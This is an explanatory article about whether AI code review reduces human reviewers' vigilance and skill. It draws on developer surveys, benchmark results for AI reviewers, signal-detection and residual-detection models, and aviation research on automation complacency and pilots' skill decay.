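# Measuring whether AI code review makes software developers less vigilant

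## What is AI code review, and how might it make people less careful?

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it is added to the team's shared code. In AI code review, software built on a large language model does some or all of this reading. It comments on the proposed change, and at some companies it also approves or rejects it. Most developers who use such tools think their reviews have improved. The worry is that human reviewers who know a machine has already checked a change may read it less carefully. After a year or two of this, they may be unable to find what the machine missed, even when they try. The first problem is a lapse of attention and the second is a loss of skill. A team could have either problem without the other, and would need different evidence to detect each.

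### From pull request to merge

A programmer who wants to change shared code works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual review process. The programmer or a routing tool picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the changed lines and comment on particular ones, and the programmer replies or revises the code. This repeats until the reviewers accept the change or someone abandons it. An accepted change then merges into the shared code.

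Code review is one of several safeguards against bugs. At Meta, automated tests also run on each pull request (which Meta calls a "diff"), the company releases changes in stages, and engineers watch the logs so that they can quickly undo a bad change, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). A bug that an inattentive reviewer misses may therefore never reach users, and if it does, the other safeguards have also failed to stop it.

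Code review grew out of the formal inspections that Michael Fagan of IBM proposed in 1976. These had six stages, from planning to follow-up, and could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. This history comes from *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper arguing that coding agents should now take over from human inspectors. Modern review is much lighter, and developers do it through a web tool in between other work.

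Finding defects is the most obvious purpose of code review, but it accounts for a small share of what reviewers write. In a study of Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. Most of the rest concerned style, small improvements and questions about the author's intention. Because the 15% is a share of comments, it doesn't show what proportion of defects the reviewers caught. *The End of Code Review*, which argues against human review, reports that the same researchers concluded that reviews at Microsoft did not find deep errors of logic. Showing a decline since AI arrived requires a measured baseline, which may turn out to be low.

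Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, stresses the purposes of review other than finding bugs. Reviewers learn how the system works, junior engineers learn how experienced ones think, and the team comes to share ownership of its code. Some of this also helps with finding bugs, because a reviewer who no longer knows the system has less to check a change against. Review also establishes who is responsible, because a named person has agreed to the change. Partly for that reason, the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request, as Newman and colleagues note.

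### Where the AI reviewer enters

An AI reviewer can come before the human, beside the human, or instead of one.

In the first arrangement, the developer who wrote the code runs the AI reviewer and fixes what it finds before asking a colleague to look. Newman and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those asked about AI review strategies, 69% had used a step like this or seen it used. Developers also found it among the most helpful strategies.

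The AI reviewer posts its comments on the pull request, where the human reads them along with the code. Of the survey respondents, 93% had seen a review bot do this on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

AI replaces human reviewers less often, but some companies now allow it. Meta's system, RADAR, checks a change with fixed rules, then a model that estimates the risk of an incident, then a language model that reviews the code. RADAR accepts a change automatically only if the language model gives a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 and places every part of the change in a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing dead code or adding tests. A change that fails any check goes to a person. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Some of the merged changes were left for a person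 to review afterwards, and others had no human review. Newman and colleagues mention a mid-sized company where AI review has largely replaced human review.

The AI's place in the review process affects how human review can suffer. If the AI alone decides whether to approve a change, no human reviewer's attention can lapse on it, but reviewers get less practice. If the AI reviews the code first, the human reads cleaner code and finds fewer bugs per hour of searching. If the human sees the AI's comments while reviewing, the comments can influence where they look.

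### AI as author, and the growing queue

An AI reviewer checks code, while a coding agent writes it with little human help. Teams often adopt both at once, and much of the evidence about "AI and code review" is about people reading code that agents wrote. The two need to be distinguished because a developer can miss the same bug by trusting either one too much. They might approve an agent's change because it looks polished, or approve a change because the AI reviewer found nothing. Labelling agent-written code could help only with the first problem, and hiding the AI reviewer's comments until the human has finished reading could help only with the second.

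Coding agents now write a lot of code. They started more than 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting service GitHub in September 2026, about 110 million, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual figures as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). Google said in April 2026 that 75% of its new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic puts its own share above 90%, according to TechSpot. Both are AI companies describing their own code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey by the firm Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, and adds that no one has measured the share for the whole industry.

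Somebody has to review all this, and the amount to review has grown quickly at Meta. In a year, the number of significant lines per change landed by a human rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the second increase to AI agents. If both growth rates held for the same set of changes, each developer would be sending about three times as many lines to review as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Changes have grown outside Meta too. Houck cites data from the analytics company DX in which the median pull request grew by 64%.

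In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. When asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. AI reviewers do not seem to have made it easier to keep up. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because long review queues had led them to use it.

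This load makes vigilance harder to measure because it causes missed bugs by itself. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) maps the causes and effects that working programmers describe in blog posts and Reddit threads. Two of the effects they describe most often are that a heavy load turns reading into skimming, and that clean, idiomatic code lowers a reviewer's guard. Both can happen without an AI reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these are hypotheses drawn from what people wrote online, but a team that ignored them could easily blame its AI reviewer for missed bugs that resulted from the amount or style of code its coding agents wrote.

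### Vigilance and the ways it fails

Psychologists who study pilots, plant operators and doctors have a vocabulary for this, and it carries over to code fairly well.

*Vigilance* means actively looking, over a long period, for faults that are rare and that no signal points to. On the fifteenth pull request of the day, a vigilant reviewer still checks how the code handles an empty list.

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than its real error rate warrants. Suppose an AI reviewer misses a third of the security holes in a team's code, and a developer who has never checked how often it misses them skims the login module because the AI has already reviewed it. This is complacency because the reviewer misses so many holes. If it missed only one in ten thousand, skimming might be a good use of the developer's time.

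*Automation bias* means relying on an automated aid's output, or lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself. A reviewer shows it by approving a file because the AI left no comments on it. Developers can also show it by following a bad comment. One developer told Newman and colleagues that some AI comments made no sense but looked plausible, so people changed the code to match and introduced new problems. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate or two aspects of the same thing. Distinguishing them is useful in code review because a person can read attentively and still defer to a confidently worded comment.

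*Habituation* means responding less to the same kind of event as it is repeated. A developer reads the first warning about a missing error check carefully, but by the fiftieth just clicks "dismiss". This can happen even if the developer has formed no view of the tool's reliability.

*Skill decay* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, an engineer who was good at spotting race conditions, bugs that appear only when two operations finish in an unlucky order, might be unable to find one after leaving them to the AI for two years. A new graduate who never learned to spot race conditions would also miss them, but this is not skill decay, and comparing the graduate's results from year to year would not reveal the problem.

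### Four routes to a missed bug

If the AI reviewer misses a bug, a human who then reads the change can miss it too, in at least four ways.

The human reviewer may expect the AI to have caught any problems, and so read less of everything. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Many also recognized that the tools miss things, with 54% saying that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. Overreliance was the only major difficulty with AI review for which the researchers could report no helpful strategy from developers. However, worry is a poor measure of vigilance, because conscientious people worry even when their reviews are fine, and a complacent reviewer might report no worry.

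A reviewer can also work as hard as ever, but only where the AI has commented. Of the developers who described how they respond to AI comments, 89% checked whether the comments were valid and 57% used them to understand the change or to guide their attention. Checking comments takes effort, but it may not lead reviewers to bugs the AI didn't flag. A team's review time could therefore hold steady, or even rise, while nobody reads the rest of the file.

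Growing used to good output takes longer. A reviewer who has read two hundred sound changes from a coding agent, or two hundred accurate reports from an AI reviewer, has gained little from checking carefully and starts to check less carefully. Before AI, reviewers similarly went easier on colleagues whose code usually worked. Because the effect builds up over weeks or months, an experiment that lasts an afternoon could miss it.

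AI code review could erode developers' skills by giving them less practice. The classic argument that automation has this effect comes from "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, along with the tiring job of watching the machine. Doing the work by hand used to keep the operator's skills fresh, but watching does not. When something goes wrong that the automation cannot handle, the operator has to step in with skills that have gone unused. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the need to train operators.

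Code review is a close parallel. If the AI removes the ordinary bugs, the human must find the difficult ones without the daily practice the ordinary ones provided. Coding agents may make this worse. In material that Agarwal and colleagues collected, programmers argue that reviewing skill depends on coding skill, and that people who mostly review write too little code to maintain their coding skill.

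Others in the same material believe that reading agents' code makes developers better at spotting subtle bugs. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said that their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, so some developers may be losing one skill while gaining another. The same survey gives the best reason to doubt that AI review does harm overall: 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. But these are opinions about the combined work of the reviewer and the tool. A reviewer could become much less careful while the two together still caught more bugs than the reviewer used to catch alone. The loss would be noticeable only with bugs that the tool cannot detect, or when the tool was unavailable.

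All four routes lead to bugs in released software, and so can overloading a reviewer who has no AI help. A team therefore can't identify the cause from a count of such bugs alone. The remedies have little in common. Training, for example, won't help reviewers who could find the bug but have stopped looking. To choose a remedy, the team needs measurements that show whether its reviewers expect too much of the AI, search only where it comments, have become less attentive after a long run of good output, or could no longer find the bug if they tried.

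## How can lost vigilance be told apart from sensible trust?

A developer who reads code less closely after an AI has checked it may be trusting the AI sensibly. People stop double-checking things that rarely go wrong, and they are usually right to. For example, few programmers inspect the machine code that their compiler produces. The change is complacency only if the AI reviewer's error rate warrants closer checking, and showing that requires measuring both how often the AI errs and how closely the developer checks the code.

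### How much checking is enough?

Researchers faced this problem long before AI code review, when studying control rooms and cockpits, where operators watch many dials. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if they check a dial less often than an ideal observer would. A missed fault doesn't show complacency, because even an ideal observer has to look away from each dial to watch the others, and will miss some faults that come and go in the meantime. *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that the word blames the operator for what may be poor system design.

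Applying this standard means working out the ideal rate, which is very difficult for people who supervise machines, according to SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to do so for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, using a model that assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed that people working with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone doesn't always justify looking less.

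The argument for checking less closely in code review is that the reviewer's time is limited. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A developer with a long review queue is in that position, and may be shifting attention to where it does more good.

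Whether skimming is sensible depends on how often the AI reviewer misses defects and how much work an escaped defect creates. Suppose, with invented figures, that one pull request in 20 contains a serious defect, the AI reviewer catches 70% of these, and a careful 20-minute reading would catch half of the rest. The reading then finds a defect in 0.75% of pull requests, so it saves time overall only if an escaped defect creates more than about 44 hours of work for the team. If the AI caught 98%, the threshold would be about 670 hours. Skimming a change to a help page is defensible at either catch rate, but skimming a change to the payment system is hard to defend at 70%. A developer who skims without knowing how often the AI reviewer misses defects may be making the right choice, but only by luck.

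### What the AI and the human catch together

Two rates describe how an AI reviewer and a human divide the work. The AI's detection rate, *a*, is the share of all defects that it catches. The residual detection rate, *h*, is the share of the remaining defects that the human catches. If the team fixes everything that either of them finds, then:

joint detection rate = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

In this example, a developer who neither has nor expects AI help would catch 50 of 100 defects, so the unassisted detection rate, *u*, is 0.5. The table shows what happens when *h* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 with a good AI reviewer and with a weaker one.

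| AI detection rate *a* | Residual detection rate *h* | Caught by AI | Added by human | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 73 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40 | 6 | 46 |

With the better AI reviewer, the fall in *h* means 12 more defects are missed, but the pair still catches far more than the developer used to catch alone. With the weaker one, 24 more are missed, and the pair catches fewer than the developer did alone. The pair with the weaker tool breaks even when 0.4 + 0.6*h* = 0.5, or *h* = 1/6. In general, the pair does better than the unaided developer when *h* is above (*u* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). If *a* is higher than *u*, the pair does better however far *h* falls.

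A team that went from catching 50 defects to catching 73 has good reason to keep its AI reviewer, yet its developers are letting through 12 defects that they would have caught if they were as careful as before. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how serious those 12 defects are and on what the developers did with the time they saved. The loss of vigilance also becomes harder to measure as the AI improves. If *a* is 0.95, only five defects in every 100 are left to test the human on.

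The formula assumes that the human acts on every correct comment from the AI, which may be too generous. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled experts who read breast X-rays using software that marks suspicious features. Their more general model has one human failure rate for cases where the machine succeeds and another for cases where it fails. Suppose developers act on 90% of an AI reviewer's correct comments. With *a* at 0.7 and *h* at 0.1, the pair catches 63 + 3 = 66 of every 100 defects, fewer than the 70 that the AI finds by itself.

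A team can estimate these quantities from its production records, but those records leave out defects that nobody discovers. It can estimate *h* more directly by planting bugs.

### Why the leftover bugs may be harder

The table starts *h* at 0.5 because the developer catches half of all bugs unaided. That value would be right only if the bugs the AI misses were no harder for people to catch than the others.

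Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 defects are easy and 40 are hard. The developer alone catches 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, which is 42 + 8 = 50 as before. The AI catches 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, which is 54 + 16 = 70. It misses 6 easy defects and 24 hard ones. A developer who reads as carefully as ever will catch about 9 of those 30, so *h* is 0.3. A team that expected 0.5 would wrongly conclude that its developer had become less vigilant.

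Strigini and colleagues express this overlap as a covariance. The chance that both human and machine miss a case is the product of their separate miss rates plus the covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. In the example, the product is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the covariance is 0.06, so the pair misses 21 defects instead of 15. The covariance can be negative if the machine is good at what people find hard. They also warn that a reader's performance without the aid may not predict performance with it, because the aid may change how the person reads.

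The baseline for *h* should therefore come from unaided reviewers on the kind of defects the AI misses. One way to get it is to run the AI reviewer on old pull requests whose bugs are now known, pick out the bugs it misses, and count how many of those the human reviewers caught at the time.

### Noticing less or objecting less

A detection rate also depends on how readily a reviewer objects. A reviewer who flagged every pull request would catch every defect, but their reviews would be useless. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell good code from bad and their willingness to call code bad.

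In this theory, each pull request arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Defective changes arouse more on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags any change that arouses more suspicion than a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. A team can calculate it from the share of defective changes that the reviewer flags (the hit rate) and the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags (the false-alarm rate):

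*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes about −1.3. The cut-off, measured from the average sound code change, is −*z*(false-alarm rate). A higher cut-off means the reviewer is less willing to flag changes.

Two hypothetical developers, Ana and Ben, had identical records before their team adopted AI review. Each has since reviewed 200 defective changes and 200 sound ones.

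| | Defective changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Sensitivity *d*′ | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before AI | 100 | 20 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ana, with AI | 60 | 7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Ben, with AI | 60 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Ana and Ben now each catch 30% of the defects instead of 50%. Ana can tell good code from bad as well as before, but she needs to be more suspicious before she objects. Perhaps she notices something odd and lets it go because the AI left no comment. Ben objects as readily as before, but he has become worse at telling good code from bad.

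The shift in how Ana reviews could be sensible. Suppose one code change in five used to be defective, and the AI reviewer now leads authors to fix 70% of those before Ana sees them. Only about one in 17 is then defective when it reaches her. An ideal observer who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would now require about four times as much evidence before flagging a change. If missed defects are much worse than false alarms, the ideal observer would require less evidence, but the amount would still rise as defects became rarer.

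Ben's sensitivity may be lower because he is skimming, because he has lost the skill, or for some other reason, and *d*′ alone can't distinguish these causes. If his unassisted detection rate is as high as ever when he knows that no AI will help, he still has the skill but isn't using it in his ordinary work. If he does badly there too, skill decay becomes a serious possibility. The comparison has to use bugs of similar difficulty, because the bugs that the AI missed may be harder to find, which could lower anyone's *d*′.

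### What AI reviewers catch and miss

How much harm a lapse does depends on *a*. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of *a*. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of them a human reviewer caught the bug before merge, and in the other half somebody found it afterwards. The AI reviewer gets the project as it stood at the time and isn't told that there is a bug. It succeeds if a majority of three language models judge that one of its five top-ranked comments identifies the bug.

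The best AI reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. A model from five months earlier caught 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so some bugs are hard for both humans and AI.

These results also give a baseline for *h*. Human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs. The researchers set that figure by how they built the sample, although they report finding similar numbers of caught and missed bugs. Humans and AI together would have caught 82.1%, so the humans caught about 36% of the bugs that the AI missed (10.2 points out of 28.1). If the two had failed independently, the combined total would have been about 86%. None of these human reviewers had seen the comments that Opus 5 made in the test, so reliance on those comments can't explain the gap between 50% and 36%. A team that used 50% as its baseline and then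 measured 36% would wrongly infer a decline.

The AI reviewers were worse at reviewing large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and changes meant to fix another bug. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of the rest of the project or running the code. The AI reviewers opened the file with the defect in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes the author's description misled them. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request both described what the code was supposed to do.

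Human reviewers were better than the AI at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A developer who leaves reliability to the AI and concentrates on maintainability could therefore be dividing the work well, even though *h* would fall on a test made up of reliability bugs.

The AI performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A 25.5% drop would reduce an *a* of 0.7 to around 0.5, close to the range where a careless human working with the AI can do worse than a careful human alone. A team therefore needs to measure *a* on its own code.

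The AI reviewer's effort setting also matters. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The largest model, Opus 5.5, rejected 33% of the wrong changes at low effort and 55% at high effort. If a human alone would catch half of such changes, which is probably optimistic, the break-even *h* is about 0.25 at low effort, and at high effort the AI alone would catch more than the human.

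Across all models and settings, the AI reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong changes and 27 of 315 correct ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.2 and a cut-off of about 1.4. They missed many faults partly because their cut-off for rejecting a change was high. Some of these misses may not be real, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

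### The case for ending human review

If human review adds little, a team could remove the human reviewer instead of worrying about vigilance. *The End of Code Review* argues for this from existing evidence. The human's contribution in the formula is (1 − *a*)*h*, which shrinks as *a* rises, while developers at large organisations still spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. The paper also argues that *h* is already very low for code written by coding agents, because such code looks right and passes its tests, and checking it properly is so tiring that people approve it as a formality. It proposes that AI reviewers approve most changes, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

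AI reviewers are improving quickly, which supports this argument, but the human contribution in CRBugBench was still about ten bugs in every 100. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams should skip human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would matter little. The two papers agree about the extremes but disagree about ordinary work such as bug fixes. *The End of Code Review* counts these among the changes that AI can approve alone, yet the odds that an AI reviewer would catch a bug in a bug fix were only about half those for a new feature.

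The argument for abolishing human review because reviewers rubber-stamp the code also depends on why *h* is low. If reviewers could catch a third of the AI's misses but have stopped trying, a team could restore their attention instead of removing them. If they would miss those bugs even when trying hard, their approval adds little. A team could find out which is true by measuring *h* alongside the unassisted detection rate, but it would have to do so before abolishing human review.

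Another objection is that an AI author and an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that when their errors overlap heavily, the rate at which both miss a defect approaches the rate for one alone. Models from the same family share much of their design and training data, so a reviewer may miss the same bugs that a coding agent from its family fails to notice in its own work. An *a* measured on human-written bugs would then be too high for agent-written code.

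How often this happens is uncertain. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) studied a large set of reviews in which both author and reviewer were AI systems, but public records rarely show which model was used or which defects the code contained. The paper proposes planting known bugs and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model and an independent one.

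*The End of Code Review* acknowledges the problem of shared blind spots and recommends specialised AI reviewers for security. For missed defects generally, it suggests requiring several independent AI reviewers to agree, perhaps using different models. The evidence that different models would help is mixed. In CRBugBench, one model caught 57.3% of the bugs alone. Combining three of its own reviews raised this to 60.8%, while combining reviews from three different models raised it to only 59.8%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found a much larger benefit from variety. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak did not count false alarms, which accumulate when a team pools all the comments from several reviewers. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where information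 had been deleted from the paper. Code can also have omissions, such as a missing permission check.

Even a person who knows something the AI doesn't can make the result worse by combining their evidence with the AI's badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap, and so count the same evidence twice. Once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than the person does with its help. If people combine the evidence correctly, they always add something, however capable the AI is. In the model, training people to allow for the overlap, or showing them which of the AI's information is new, raises the level of ability the AI must reach before it does better alone.

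## What did automation do to pilots' attention and skill?

Aviation researchers were measuring lapses in attention and loss of skill long before AI code review existed. They planted faults in flight simulators to see who noticed, and switched off the automation to see what pilots could still do. In several of these experiments, people using a helpful but imperfect automated aid missed faults that people without it easily caught.

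### How attention fades during a watch

In the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens, despite extensive training and strong motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies.

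Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial, one step per second, and report when it skipped a step. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it. A telephone message urging people to try harder also helped, though the interruption itself may have woken them up. Warning them about a supposed danger period had no effect.

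These people had no automated aid, so attention can fade without one. A team that compared tired reviewers today with fresh reviewers from before it adopted AI could easily blame the AI for lapses caused by tiredness. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments showing that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are less frequent. If an AI reviewer removes most bugs before a human looks, the human may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining bugs, even without trusting the AI at all.

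Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, describes two experiments from 1963 with conflicting results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became less willing to report a signal, like Ana in the earlier example. Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor concluded that observers became worse at telling signals from non-signals, like Ben. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which reduces both correct reports and false alarms.

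Suppose a third developer, Chloe, began with the same record as Ana and Ben but now approves 40% of pull requests unread and reads the rest as well as before. She flags 60 of 200 defective changes and 12 of 200 sound ones. Her *d*′ falls from 1.3 to 1.0 and her cut-off rises from 1.3 to 1.6, as if she had become less perceptive and more reluctant to object. To identify the real problem, her team would need to know which changes she had read.

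### Faults that the automation missed

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch malfunctions when automation does most of the monitoring. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the dials and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

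*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives an early account of the experiment, with 24 participants. In each ten-minute block, the automation caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions. This number stayed the same for some participants and alternated from one block to the next for the others. Participants had ten seconds to respond to a malfunction before it disappeared.

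After the fourth block, participants with the alternating automation caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with constant automation caught far fewer. Both groups had done well when they watched the dials without help, so the constant-automation group had the ability but wasn't using it. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, that group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other.

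Competing tasks can excuse a missed fault, as Moray and Inagaki argued, but here the participants who caught more faults steered and managed fuel just as well as the others. The others could apparently have checked the dials more often with little effect on those tasks.

It made no clear difference whether the constant automation caught 14 malfunctions or 9, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. If the same is true of code review, a mediocre AI reviewer could reduce vigilance as much as a good one while leaving far more bugs for the human to find.

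The effect depended on people being busy with other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people only had to watch the dials, they detected faults very well whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A team that tested its developers on one pull request during a quiet afternoon might therefore find nothing wrong, even if those developers skimmed code when they had a long review queue.

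### Following the aid, or its silence

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on two forms of automation bias. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, Skitka describes how eighty students flew simulated flights containing 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that told them when to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to prompt them at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

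Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events that it did not flag, a residual detection rate of 59%. Students without it missed 3% of those events, an unassisted detection rate of 97%. Both groups faced the same events, so the difference can't be due to the aid leaving harder ones behind, as it might be in code review. A software team could copy this design by giving the same bugs to reviewers with and without AI help.

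The students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Those with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it, because the aid was usually right.

Excessive faith in the aid's accuracy doesn't seem to explain the errors. On average, students thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Telling developers how often their AI reviewer misses bugs may therefore not be enough to make them check the code themselves.

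In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no difference in omission or commission errors. The second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a second code reviewer has other work to do. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions also made no difference. Training affected commission errors but not omission errors.

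These were students in a simplified cockpit, but working pilots made commission errors too. In a more realistic simulation, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such a warning was not enough evidence of a fire. Developers' survey answers about how they treat AI comments could also differ from what they actually do.

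### What pilots could do with the automation off

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether 16 airline pilots had kept their flying skills. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours each, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation in turn. The researchers separately scored how well the pilots controlled the aircraft by hand, navigated, and recognised failed instruments.

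The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only 2 of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off. The 16 pilots made some errors of speed and altitude but rarely strayed off course.

Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older radio-navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

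The researchers then planted three instrument failures and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Failed instrument | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
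| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

A single pass-or-fail score would have hidden most of this. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate or did not respond in time. Similarly, a developer might sense that some code is odd but be unable to work out what will go wrong. That developer would need different practice from one who notices nothing.

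The experiment doesn't prove that automation eroded these skills, because it had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. Decay is a likely explanation for the navigation errors, since all 16 pilots had trained extensively with the older equipment and none still practised with it. It is a less certain explanation for the instrument failures, because three pilots reported no considerable early training in recognising them.

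Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that whether pilots keep their skills depends on how actively they follow what the automation is doing. If so, developers who read code attentively after an AI has checked it may keep their skills too. But the correlation is imprecise because there were only 16 pilots, and an inattentive pilot could do badly during the test without having lost any skill.

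### Recent practice and total experience

Other researchers found more weakness in hand-flying. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that airline pilots' basic instrument flying was below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested pilots on a difficult approach with uneven engine thrust, and examiners judged that a significant proportion flew it poorly.

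The studies probably disagree partly because they measured skill differently. Casner and colleagues counted a speed error only when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed. Ebbatson analysed the smoothness of the flight path and how pilots moved the controls, which can reveal rustiness before it causes a large error. A team that counts only missed serious bugs could likewise overlook an early decline.

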